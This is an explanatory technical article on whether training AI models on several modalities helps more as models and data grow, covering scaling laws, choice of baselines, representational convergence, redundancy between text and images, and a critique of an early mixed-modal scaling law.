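# Does the benefit of training AI on several modalities grow with scale?

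## What would it mean for the benefit of combining modalities to grow with scale?

Multimodal training means training one AI model on more than one kind of data, or modality, such as text together with images, speech or video. The first large language models were trained on text alone. Frontier systems are now increasingly trained on several modalities from the start, according to *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026).

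One reason to train a model on several modalities is that a model that has never processed an image cannot answer questions about one. A more speculative reason is that images and sound might teach a model things that also make it better at text. That would be very useful if good text is running out, as Tong, Fan and colleagues say in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026). But a forecast that multimodal learning will become dominant depends on this benefit holding steady or growing as models and datasets get larger. Whether it does depends partly on what one measures, so two people can look at the same pair of models and reach opposite answers.

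### Tokens, loss and joint training

Models of this kind work on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. Data from other modalities must first be converted into tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) used one network to turn each image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and another to turn speech into 50 tokens per second. The same training procedure then works on every modality.

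Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over data held out from training. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% (e⁻²). Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or about 7.4 in this example.

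Aghajanyan and colleagues also used perplexity to define a modality. They treated two datasets as distinct modalities if a model trained on the first had more than three times the normal perplexity on the second. This definition is broader than everyday usage, since it makes computer code and chemical formulas modalities of their own.

Losses in different modalities can't be meaningfully compared. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited model would still have a loss of 1.91 on their text, 4.36 on their audio and 5.67 on their images, but those numbers depend heavily on how the converters divide the data. Tong and colleagues' models learn to remove noise from images, a method called diffusion, instead of predicting images as discrete tokens. Their image loss is a squared error, which isn't measured in nats. The sensible comparison is therefore always within one modality,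 such as text loss with and without images in the training mix.

Joint training can start at the beginning of pretraining, which is called early fusion or native multimodal training, or after the model has trained on text alone, which is called late fusion. *LoopVL* (2026) is a recent example of late fusion. Its developers trained a language model on 75 billion text tokens, attached a separately trained image encoder, trained only the connection between the two, and then trained the language model and the connection together.

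"Early fusion" and "late fusion" can also refer to where in the network the modalities meet. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) use the terms this way in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*. Their early-fusion models feed image patches almost directly into the main network, while their late-fusion models pass images through a separate encoder first. They trained both designs from scratch on all modalities, so both are early fusion in the timing sense.

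Networks also differ in how much the modalities share parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense network, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) network has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In the models of Khandelwal and colleagues, the router picks 2 of 16 experts for each token, and one more expert handles every token. The largest model in their main experiments has 8.3 billion parameters but uses 2.6 billion for each token. MoE is attractive for joint training because text and image tokens can use partly separate parameters and so interfere with each other less.

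### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. Nearly all the work on joint training starts from the one that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 text models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

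Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B and the exponents a and b come from the fit.

- **E** is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text.
- **A/Nᵃ** is the extra loss from having a model of finite size, even a perfectly trained one.
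- **B/Dᵇ** is the extra loss from having trained on finite data for a finite number of steps.

Their fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those into the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats. No method can remove more than the last two terms, so training on images could lower the loss of a model that size on plain text by at most about a quarter of a nat.

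The exponents set how fast the removable part shrinks. With b = 0.28, ten times the data divides the data term by 1.9, so each further tenfold increase reduces the term by a smaller amount but never to zero.

The formula has only one D, so it has no term for a second modality. Khandelwal and colleagues adapt it by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities, which rise or fall depending on what else is in the training mix. For MoE networks, Khandelwal and colleagues count all the parameters in N, while Shukor and colleagues count only the ones active for a given token, so the size terms in the two laws do not measure quite the same thing.

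### Synergy, interference and the choice of baseline

Joint training shows synergy on a modality when it gives a lower loss on that modality than a unimodal baseline, which is a model trained on the same amount of that modality's data and nothing else. It shows interference, which some papers call competition, when it gives a higher loss. Aghajanyan and colleagues define the terms this way, and they use "competition barrier" for the combination of model size and data at which one changes to the other.

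That definition depends on the condition "with the same amount of that modality's data". If training alongside images makes each text token as useful as 1.5 tokens in text-only training, a joint model has in effect 1.5 times the data of a text-only model that saw the same text. With b = 0.34, the value that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted for text, 1.5 to the power b is about 1.15, so the joint model's data term is about 13% lower, which counts as synergy.

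If we instead hold the total number of tokens fixed and give half of them to images, the joint model has half as much text as the text-only model. Images still make that text worth 1.5 times as much, so it is equivalent to 0.75 of the text-only model's text, and the joint model's data term is 10% higher. With an even split, images would have to double the value of the text for the joint model to match the text-only model's data term.

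Real experiments show the same dependence. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. Adding raw video slightly improved perplexity on web text, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse.

Combining modalities looks much less beneficial when the total number of training tokens is fixed. For *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford trained a series of models on one trillion tokens each and varied only the mixture ratio, the share of tokens from each modality. Text perplexity was 15.48 when text made up 90% of the tokens and 19.27 when it made up 10%. The difference is 0.22 nats, nearly as much as Chinchilla's loss could still have fallen.

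However, a model trained on mixed data can beat a specialist even when both train on the same number of tokens. Tong and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about images. A model given 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of video, text or captioned images beat one given 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. The likely reason is that question-answering data is much narrower than web text, so more of it soon adds little.

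A third option is to fix the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which for a dense model is roughly 6 × N × D. This is the same as fixing the total number of tokens if the models are the same size, but not if developers pick the best model size for each budget. At 10²¹ operations, Tong and colleagues report that joint training gave slightly better text perplexity than text-only training for dense models (13.3 against 13.6) and slightly worse for MoE models (12.3 against 12.0). Both differences are around 0.02 nats. Such comparisons also have to specify whether the text-only model gets as much compute as the joint model used in total or only as much as it used on text. Matching the total is a much harder test for joint training.

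The right baseline depends on what is scarce. A developer who has spare compute but has already used all the good text should hold the amount of text constant, while one who is short of compute should hold compute constant. A developer who needs both a text model and an image model can hold the number of tokens per modality constant, because training one joint model on both datasets takes about as much compute as training two separate models of the same size.

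A joint run with the same text as a text-only run has more training steps, so some of its effect might come from the extra steps. To check for this, the Meta and Oxford researchers repeated a comparison against a run in which the second modality still passed through the model but training ignored its errors, and they got consistent results. The amount of image in one token is also fairly arbitrary. Aghajanyan and colleagues used 1,024 tokens per picture, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used 256. Any comparison that fixes the total number of tokens depends on that choice.

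### A gap in loss, extra data, or new abilities

Suppose everyone agrees on the baseline and fixes the text. "The benefit grows with scale" can still mean several things.

The most direct measure of the benefit is the gap in loss, which is the text-only model's loss minus the joint model's, in nats. Another is equivalent extra data, or how much more text the text-only model would need to match the joint model's loss. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) used this measure for models trained first on English text and then on Python code. To match a small model trained on English and then on 300,000 characters of Python, a model of the same size without the English would have needed about 1,000 times as much Python.

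These two measures can move in opposite directions. In the 1.5-times example, the text-only model's data term might start at 0.40 nats, a value chosen for illustration. The models are the same size, so the other terms of the law cancel out of the gap.

| Text data | Data term, text only (nats) | Data term, joint (nats) | Gap (nats) | Equivalent extra text | Extra text, in multiples of the starting dataset |
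|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.052 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10× | 0.183 | 0.159 | 0.024 | 50% | 5 |
| 100× | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000× | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 50% | 500 |

The joint model's data term is 13% lower in every row. But the term itself shrinks about 10.5-fold as data grows 1,000-fold, and the gap in nats shrinks with it. Three descriptions of the benefit are therefore correct. It shrinks in loss, stays at 50% as a share of the dataset, and grows 1,000-fold in the amount of text it replaces, from half the starting dataset to 500 times that dataset.

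It is hard for the gap in nats to grow if images help only by making data go further. To keep the gap at 0.052 nats after a 100-fold increase in data, images would have to make text worth about 17 times as much, instead of 1.5 times. After a 1,000-fold increase, no multiplier would be large enough, because the whole data term would be only 0.038 nats and the gap cannot exceed it. A lasting gap would need a lower E. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as a property of the text, which no choice of training data can alter. E could fall if the test supplied a picture along with its caption, but that would change what is being tested.

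The constant multiplier of 1.5 is a simplification. In the Python experiments, when Python was scarce, the multiplier fell about 6.6-fold with ten times as much Python and rose about 2.4-fold with a model ten times larger. Training on English first hurt small models that had plenty of Python. Equivalent data can also be negative across modalities. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that adding 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens cancels the effect of about 51 billion of the text tokens.

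Equivalent data is probably the better guide to what a developer would pay. Adding 50% more text is cheap when the dataset is small, but may be impossible when the dataset already contains most of the good text in existence. Equivalent data is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the difference. Judging that requires comparing abilities: whether the jointly trained model answers more questions correctly, writes better code or does things that the unimodal model cannot do at all. Entirely new abilities are clearest on questions whose answer depends on information available only when both modalities are seen together (synergistic information).

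Loss is an imperfect stand-in for abilities. Shukor and colleagues found that the designs with lower loss also scored higher after fine-tuning on captioning and questions about images, but they tested this only on small models and describe the wider relation as an open question. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, the researchers cut the share of training tokens devoted to generating images from 25% to 5% and gave the difference to text. The model's image loss worsened from 0.261 to 0.272, but its scores improved on two benchmarks of how well generated pictures match their prompts, from 0.467 to 0.482 and from 0.676 to 0.689.

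## Why might the benefit grow with scale, and why might it shrink?

People usually give one of two reasons to expect joint training to help more at larger scale. Larger models have room for several modalities, so the modalities interfere with each other less. Better models may also represent images and text in increasingly similar ways, which would let a model learn about one modality from data in the other. People who expect the benefit to shrink point out that a large enough text corpus already describes much of what pictures show.

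| Mechanism | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Capacity | With the data fixed, interference eases as models get larger |
| Convergence | Separately trained image and text models become more alike as they improve, and each image token becomes worth more text tokens |
| Redundancy | With the images fixed, they help less as the text corpus grows |

More capacity can only remove any harm that training on images does to a model's performance on text. With unlimited capacity, the model would do as well on text as a text-only model, and it would do better only if it also learned something useful for text from the images.

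### Larger models have room for more modalities

Using parameters for images hurts text less in a larger model, because the last few billion parameters add little to its performance on text. Under the standard scaling law, with the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, if a 1-billion-parameter model used half its parameters for images, its text loss would rise by about 0.09 nats. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rise would be about 0.02.

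Researchers met the same problem earlier with languages. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a "curse of multilinguality". As a model of fixed size takes on more languages, those with little data benefit at first, but past some point performance drops on every language. Widening the network helped enough that a model trained on 30 languages performed about as well as a narrower one trained on 7. For machine translation, *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) reports that a model with only 176 million parameters had much less interference between languages than the small models on which researchers often tested special remedies for it. Still larger models showed synergy between language pairs.

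Adding data doesn't make up for a model being too small, at least on the narrow task of turning informal spellings into standard ones. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), performance fell by about 40% with twelve languages even though each new language brought its own training data, and by about 52% when the total data was capped. The experiments can't separate a shortage of parameters from other kinds of interference. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of the representation has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so in principle the extra capacity needed is small.

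*ATLAS* (2025), a scaling law for multilingual training, separates the cost of sharing a model from the benefit of sharing data. It puts the number of languages, K, into both removable terms of the loss:

A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β

D counts only the target language's tokens. A positive φ means that extra languages use up capacity, and a negative ψ means that their data helps the target language. If both hold, enlarging the model on fixed data moves training towards synergy, because the languages compete less for capacity. Adding target-language data to a fixed model moves it back towards interference, because the other languages' data then helps less.

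When model and data grow together, the net effect depends on the exponents. With those of Hoffmann and colleagues, growing both tenfold divides the penalty by 2.2 and the benefit by 1.9, so the benefit eventually exceeds the penalty. But if a small model started with a penalty of 0.06 nats and a benefit of 0.05 (values chosen for illustration), the two would become equal only after model and data had each grown about 21-fold. The net benefit would peak at around 530-fold, at just 0.0015 nats, and then shrink. Interference can therefore turn into synergy without the net benefit growing indefinitely. The scaling laws fitted to text and images have their own interaction terms, which need not behave this way.

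Languages are also an easy case, because people could write in French nearly anything they write in English, and the tokens are of the same kind. How far the parallel extends to images depends on how much a model of images has in common with a model of text.

### Do image and text models become more alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on images and networks trained on text represent the world in similar ways, and that they become more alike as they improve. They argued that images and captions reflect the same underlying world, and that networks trained on either are converging on the same statistical model of it.

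A network's representation of an input is a list of numbers that it computes while processing that input. A vision model's numbers and a language model's numbers have no common coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model represents similarly. For each of 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, they found the 10 other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and the 10 other captions that a language model represents most similarly to the image's caption. The score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common, counting a caption as a match for its own image. It is 1 if the lists always contain the same items and about 0.01 if they are unrelated.

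Alignment scores rose roughly linearly with how well the language models predicted text. The highest score was 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. A larger model can express more representations, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

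They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. Take a model that learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, its best solution satisfies

⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ = log [P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁)·P(x₂))] + c

The left side is the similarity of two representations. The right side, apart from the constant c, measures how much more often the two observations occur together than they would by chance. This measure depends only on the events, so a model trained in the same way on captions would learn the same similarities.

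Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and language models learn by predicting the next token, not by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the proof to joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting representations instead of raw data. Under its assumptions, models trained separately on two modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation. It also reports that a text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did. If so, ordinary language models can converge with vision models, but scaling them is a very inefficient way to get there.

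The measurements have attracted more criticism than the theory. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike because of how similarity is measured. Wider networks get higher scores on some measures even when the data are unrelated. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the highest-scoring pair. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recomputed the scores, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

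After the correction, the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. The correlation between alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when alignment was calculated with one standard measure, but stayed near 0.85 when it was calculated from shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

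*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 images, a car's nearest neighbours may be whatever other vehicles are there, and both models will pick them. With millions of images, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images, the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement held up only when they also increased the number of neighbours compared, to 1% of the collection.

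They also used 55 language models to check whether the original trend had continued. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, alignment levelled off, and the old trend line predicted the newer models' scores worse than guessing their average would have. On benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute some of this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 on noisy Wikipedia captions but 0.66 on careful, detailed ones. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with mathematical ability. This is good support for the trend, but not for full convergence. The study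 again used 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours, the coarse setting that Koepke and colleagues criticised. Even in that setting, image and text models scored only a little above 0.3, against about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

The remaining gap may never close. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) attributes it to the data. For example, two photographs of small birds on branches can have nearly identical captions (a similarity of 0.97) while a vision model rates the photographs as unrelated (−0.06). Over a whole dataset, a vision model and a text model typically disagreed about similarity about three times as much as two models of the same modality did. Analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" mostly held in text models but mostly failed in vision models.

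Gideoni and colleagues infer that scale won't remove the misalignment, but they did not measure a trend over scale, and only about 2% of the pairs they compared differed in similarity by more than 0.4.

Researchers also disagree about what the similarity scores mean. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that the structure shared by vision and language models matches human judgements, whereas *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores alone cannot show that models represent a common reality. Image and text models do come to group the world into similar categories, but the evidence falls well short of showing that they will become interchangeable, so it is safer to base forecasts on the coarse agreement.

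These comparisons don't directly measure whether joint training helps. The models were mostly trained separately, and two models can have similar representations without either being able to improve the other. Controlled tests of transfer are needed to determine whether there is a benefit.

### Text may already contain what images teach

Koepke and colleagues trace one version of the redundancy argument to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Its premise is that people write about the parts of the world that matter to them. A small corpus might never mention that lemons are yellow, but a large one will mention it many times, and a photograph of a lemon then adds little that helps a model with text.

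Even without any overlap, a fixed set of images would matter less as the amount of text grows. If the images are worth 10 billion text tokens, they add 10% to a corpus of 100 billion tokens but only 0.1% to one of 10 trillion. Overlap would make both percentages smaller.

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) ran the clearest small-scale test in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*. They trained models on 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned images, with up to 50 million tokens of captions. Some models were trained on the captions alone, some on pictures with each word as a separate label, and some on pictures with their full captions.

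With little data, the models that learned words as picture labels were better than text-only models at judging which words are related and at predicting features of what the words refer to. By 50 million tokens, the text-only models had caught up or moved ahead. Every caption came with its own image, so a shortage of images can't explain the change.

However, the visual models learned something different from the text-only ones. They were good with concrete nouns and poor with verbs, which still pictures show badly. Models given both pictures and full captions did hardly better than models given text alone. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that pictures and text provide different information, but current methods fail to combine it. This matters for forecasts because better methods could fix that problem only if the information isn't redundant.

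*Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (Yun, Sun and Pavlick, 2021) found little or no benefit from adding images or video to text training. It compared two models trained on video or images with text-only versions trained on the same captions or transcripts. On questions about everyday physical tasks, such as how to take the gloss off furniture, the visual models scored at most about three points higher. On tests of sentence meaning, the differences were around half a point. The visual models had learned from cooking videos and short image captions, so the comparison was unlikely to show a broad benefit.

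Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, independently varied the amount of text (10 or 100 million words) and the number of images (up to 4 million). Adding all the images raised the grammar score from 64.0% to 64.5% with 10 million words and lowered it from 71.3% to 70.9% with 100 million. They trained each model only once, so differences this small could easily be noise.

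A bigger problem with using this result as evidence of redundancy is that the models had not learned which words go with which pictures. When Amariucai and Warstadt tested them on matching each picture to one of 1,000 captions, the models got 0.1% right, which is chance. Testing them therefore can't show whether pictures help with words. *Language with Vision* (2022) did find that visual information significantly improved word representations learned from small corpora.

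These results fit the prediction that images help most when text is scarce, but the support comes mainly from Zhuang and colleagues. The two studies that varied the amount of text used at most 100 million words, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on, so they can't show whether the benefit keeps shrinking, levels off or returns in much larger models.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse effect in larger models, measuring how much language models learn about vision from text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, they trained models of 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then connected each one to an image encoder and gave it a fairly small amount of visual training. Models that were larger or trained on more text generally did better on questions about images.

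The kind of text also affected visual scores. With model size and total text fixed, raising the share of reasoning text (code, mathematics and science) improved scores until that share reached about 75%. A small amount of text describing how things look was essential, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

A text corpus can teach a model much of how to reason about a scene, but recognising what is in the scene still depends heavily on images. More reasoning text improved visual reasoning with all three image encoders that Han and colleagues tried, but its effect on perception varied from encoder to encoder. Removing perception examples from the visual training lowered performance most on tasks such as reading text and charts in images. Han and colleagues did not train on text and images jointly, so their results show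 what text contributes to vision but not the reverse.

### Convergence supports both sides

Huh and colleagues drew both conclusions from their hypothesis that images and text lead to the same representation. If they do, the best language model should be one trained on images as well as text, and some number of pixels should be as useful for training as a given number of words. But language models should also acquire some grounding in the visual world without any cross-modal data, so the main advantage of such data might be that models learn faster.

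The benefit of images for text can be split into two factors: how easily a model can apply what it learns from images to text, and how much of that it has not already learned from text. As the model's representations of images and text converge, the first rises and the second falls. At full convergence, the model could apply everything it learned from images, but it would already have learned all of it from text. A rising alignment score is therefore poor evidence that the benefit will grow or that it will shrink, even if everyone accepts the measurement.

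Some of the information in images rarely appears in text, and whether it helps a model depends on the task. Captions rarely give the exact pose of a car, for example, so more text won't make that information redundant. But it is also of little use for predicting what people write about cars. Images could therefore remain essential for answering questions about pictures while adding less and less to text prediction.

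The second factor also depends on the modality one wants to improve. Text is plentiful, so a language model has relatively little left to learn from other data. A modality with little data of its own has much more to gain, just as the languages with the least data gained most from multilingual training.

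## What did the first scaling law for mixed modalities predict?

The idea that synergy arrives with scale comes largely from Aghajanyan and colleagues. They trained more than 250 models on one or two modalities and fitted a scaling law with separate terms for synergy and interference. The law predicted how large a model trained on both speech and text must be to beat separate speech and text models. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to test the prediction and reported that it held.

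The same law also makes the much stronger prediction that joint training must eventually help any pair of modalities with a positive synergy term, and that the benefit must keep growing towards a ceiling. This prediction follows from the choice of formula, and the experiments hardly test it.

### The training runs

The seven modalities were text, code, molecules written as strings of characters, speech, speech with transcripts, images, and images with captions. For each one, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens. Each model saw each document only once, so the results can't be due to repeated data.

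They then chose seven of the 21 possible pairs:

- text with code, with speech, and with captioned images
- code with speech, with molecules, and with captioned images
- captioned images with transcribed speech

Each of the two datasets supplied half the tokens in every joint run. Only one of the seven pairs, captioned images with text, is directly relevant to whether images help with ordinary text. The project took two months on a cluster of 768 GPUs.

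### The law, term by term

Suppose a model with N parameters trains on D₁ tokens of one modality and D₂ tokens of another. The law for its loss is

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½·[L₁(N, D₁) + L₂(N, D₂)] − C + A/Nᵃ + B/(D₁ + D₂)ᵇ

The left side is the joint model's average loss over the two modalities. The square brackets contain the losses of two specialist models, each with as many parameters as the joint model but trained on only one of the datasets. Each specialist's loss follows the standard scaling law. If the two datasets had nothing in common, and parameters and data were unlimited, Aghajanyan and colleagues would expect the joint model to do exactly as well as the specialists.

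C is the most that joint training can lower the loss. The reasoning is that if the two datasets share information, what a model learns from one should help it predict the other, up to some maximum. C is a constant, so it doesn't change with model size or the amount of data.

The last two terms represent interference. A/Nᵃ is the added loss from fitting two modalities into one set of parameters, and B/(D₁ + D₂)ᵇ is the added loss from optimising for both with limited data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and the datasets grow. Each pair of modalities has its own C, A, B, a and b, separate from the constants in the specialists' laws.

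The law describes only the average over both modalities. If a joint model were worse at text than the text specialist but gained more on speech than it lost on text, it would still count as synergistic, even though a developer who cares only about text would call the result interference.

### The competition barrier

The joint model beats the specialists when its loss is below their average. Subtracting that average from both sides of the law leaves a simple condition, where D is the total number of tokens:

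C > A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Synergy therefore begins once the sum of the two interference terms falls below C. The competition barrier is the curve of N and D values at which that sum equals C.

Increasing only the model's size or only the amount of data isn't always enough to cross the barrier. A model with fewer than (A/C)^(1/a) parameters will never show synergy, however much data it gets, because its capacity term alone is larger than C. Similarly, no model will show synergy on fewer than (B/C)^(1/b) tokens, however large it is.

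Aghajanyan and colleagues looked for the point on the curve that needs the least compute, 6 × N × D. Raising either N or D by 1% raises compute by 1%. Raising N by 1% cuts the capacity term by about a% of its value, and raising D by 1% cuts the data term by about b% of its value. At the point of least compute, these two reductions must be equal, since otherwise a different balance of N and D would stay on the curve with less compute. If a and b are the same, each interference term is then exactly half of C.

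For speech and text, the point requiring the least compute was 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Training such a model takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1.3% of the number used to train Chinchilla.

This is the least compute that achieves synergy, but training this model isn't necessarily the best use of it. The model would get only 1.6 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla got 20. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same compute could train a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. For text alone, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives this smaller model a loss about 0.07 nats lower, so crossing the barrier isn't by itself a good reason to choose a larger model.

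### How synergy grows past the barrier

To see how the law behaves at larger scales, suppose C is 0.10 nats, and interference is 0.40 nats at 100 million parameters and falls as N to the power −0.3. These numbers are only illustrative, and the example ignores the data term.

| Parameters | Interference (nats) | C minus interference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.400 | −0.300 |
| 1 billion | 0.200 | −0.100 |
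| 10 billion | 0.100 | about 0 |
| 100 billion | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 10 trillion | 0.013 | 0.087 |

The scaling law predicted that joint training would hurt models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters and help larger ones. Researchers who tested only one of these groups would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who tested only the other.

Past the barrier, the benefit grows with model size, but each tenfold increase in size adds only half as much benefit as the one before. A model needs about 100 billion parameters to get half of the maximum benefit and about 22 trillion to get 90% of it. The maximum is 0.10 nats, which would lower perplexity by about 10%.

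Limited data lowers the maximum benefit further. If the data term stayed at 0.06 nats, the benefit could not exceed 0.04 nats, and the barrier would rise from 10 billion to about 215 billion parameters. If the data term stayed above 0.10 nats, joint training would not help at any model size.

If C is positive, interference that shrinks towards zero must eventually fall below it, whatever the modalities are. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise attributes the law's barrier to the decision to model synergy as a constant. The fit could have given a C of zero, which would have meant no barrier. But the formula cannot represent a benefit that appears at one scale and fades at a larger one. ATLAS, the multilingual law, can do so because its benefit term shrinks as the data grows.

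### Can the benefit really be constant?

With unlimited parameters and data, each specialist's loss would fall to its irreducible value E, and the joint model's average loss would be C below the average of the two specialists' values. But if E is the entropy of the test data, no choice of training data can lower it, so the joint model can't keep this advantage indefinitely when each test document contains only one modality.

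A permanent benefit makes more sense when the test presents both modalities together, such as an image with its caption. Khandelwal and colleagues leave the constant C out of their own law because they test each modality separately, but they note that it would be appropriate for paired data.

The speech had no transcripts and the text came from a separate corpus, so the two were not paired data in this sense. For this pair, C is probably better understood as a stand-in for a benefit that stayed roughly constant over the sizes tested. The largest model used in the fit was about 800 times the size of the smallest. Over that range, a constant benefit would be hard to distinguish from one that shrinks slowly, but the two lead to very different forecasts for much larger models.

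The estimate of C also depended on extrapolation. The largest model in the fit had less than a quarter as many parameters as a model at the predicted crossing for speech and text, so the estimate had to come largely from how interference declined in smaller models.

### The 30-billion-parameter test

To test the prediction, Aghajanyan and colleagues trained an existing 30-billion-parameter design on 50 billion tokens, slightly beyond the predicted point to allow for error. They trained separate models of this size on speech, on text, and on both, and did the same at 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. At each step of training, they compared the joint model's perplexity with the average perplexity of the speech-only and text-only models.

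They report that the 30-billion-parameter joint model crossed the barrier. This is a success for the law, since the model was about 4.5 times the size of the largest one used to fit it. Testing the law at a larger scale was also better practice than usual. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, found that most did not report any meaningful validation of their laws, and that only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters.

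The comparison may even have put the joint model at a disadvantage. The paper reports a batch size of one million tokens for all model sizes. If the joint run's batches also totaled one million tokens, then at any given step the joint model had seen only half as much speech as the speech specialist and half as much text as the text specialist. The definition of synergy requires only that the joint model beat specialists trained on the same amount of each modality.

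However, the test provides little evidence about growth beyond the barrier, because the law predicted that the 30-billion-parameter model would be almost exactly on it. The model had 6% more parameters and 11% more tokens than the predicted crossing point. If both exponents were 0.3, the interference terms would be only about 2% smaller than C, a benefit of about 0.002 nats in the illustrative example.

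Many other formulas could pass the same test. For example, one in which synergy peaks at 50 billion parameters and then disappears would also pass if it put the crossing near 30 billion. To tell these formulas apart, researchers would need several models well beyond the barrier and specialists of the same sizes for comparison. Aghajanyan and colleagues wrote that further scaling would probably increase the synergy, but left this to future work. They tested the predicted crossing for only one pair, so the barriers for the other six pairs remained extrapolations.

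### Problems with the printed numbers

The January 2023 preprint contains two oddities that affect how one can use its results. First, the caption to the chart of the 30-billion-parameter test defines a ratio as the specialists' average divided by the joint model's result, but describes a ratio below 1 as crossing the barrier. Under that definition, a joint model that beats the specialists would have a ratio above 1.

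The fraction is probably upside down. The chart's axis runs from 0.9 to 1.7, and the law predicts interference in the smaller models, so most of the values above 1 should represent interference. If so, the caption is right that values below 1 mean synergy.

The other problem is in the table of constants for single modalities. For a text model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, those constants give a value of about 18. This can't be a loss in nats, because guessing at random from the vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would give a loss of only 11.1. The table rounds the exponents to two decimal places, but that could change the result by only about 2.

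A perplexity of 18 would be plausible, and the paper's fitting equation may explain the number. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithm of their formula with the logarithm of the measured loss. The equation that Aghajanyan and colleagues give leaves out the second logarithm. If they fitted the law that way, their formula predicts perplexity instead of loss. But the missing logarithm might be a misprint, since *(Mis)Fitting* lists the paper as having used the usual logarithm of the loss.

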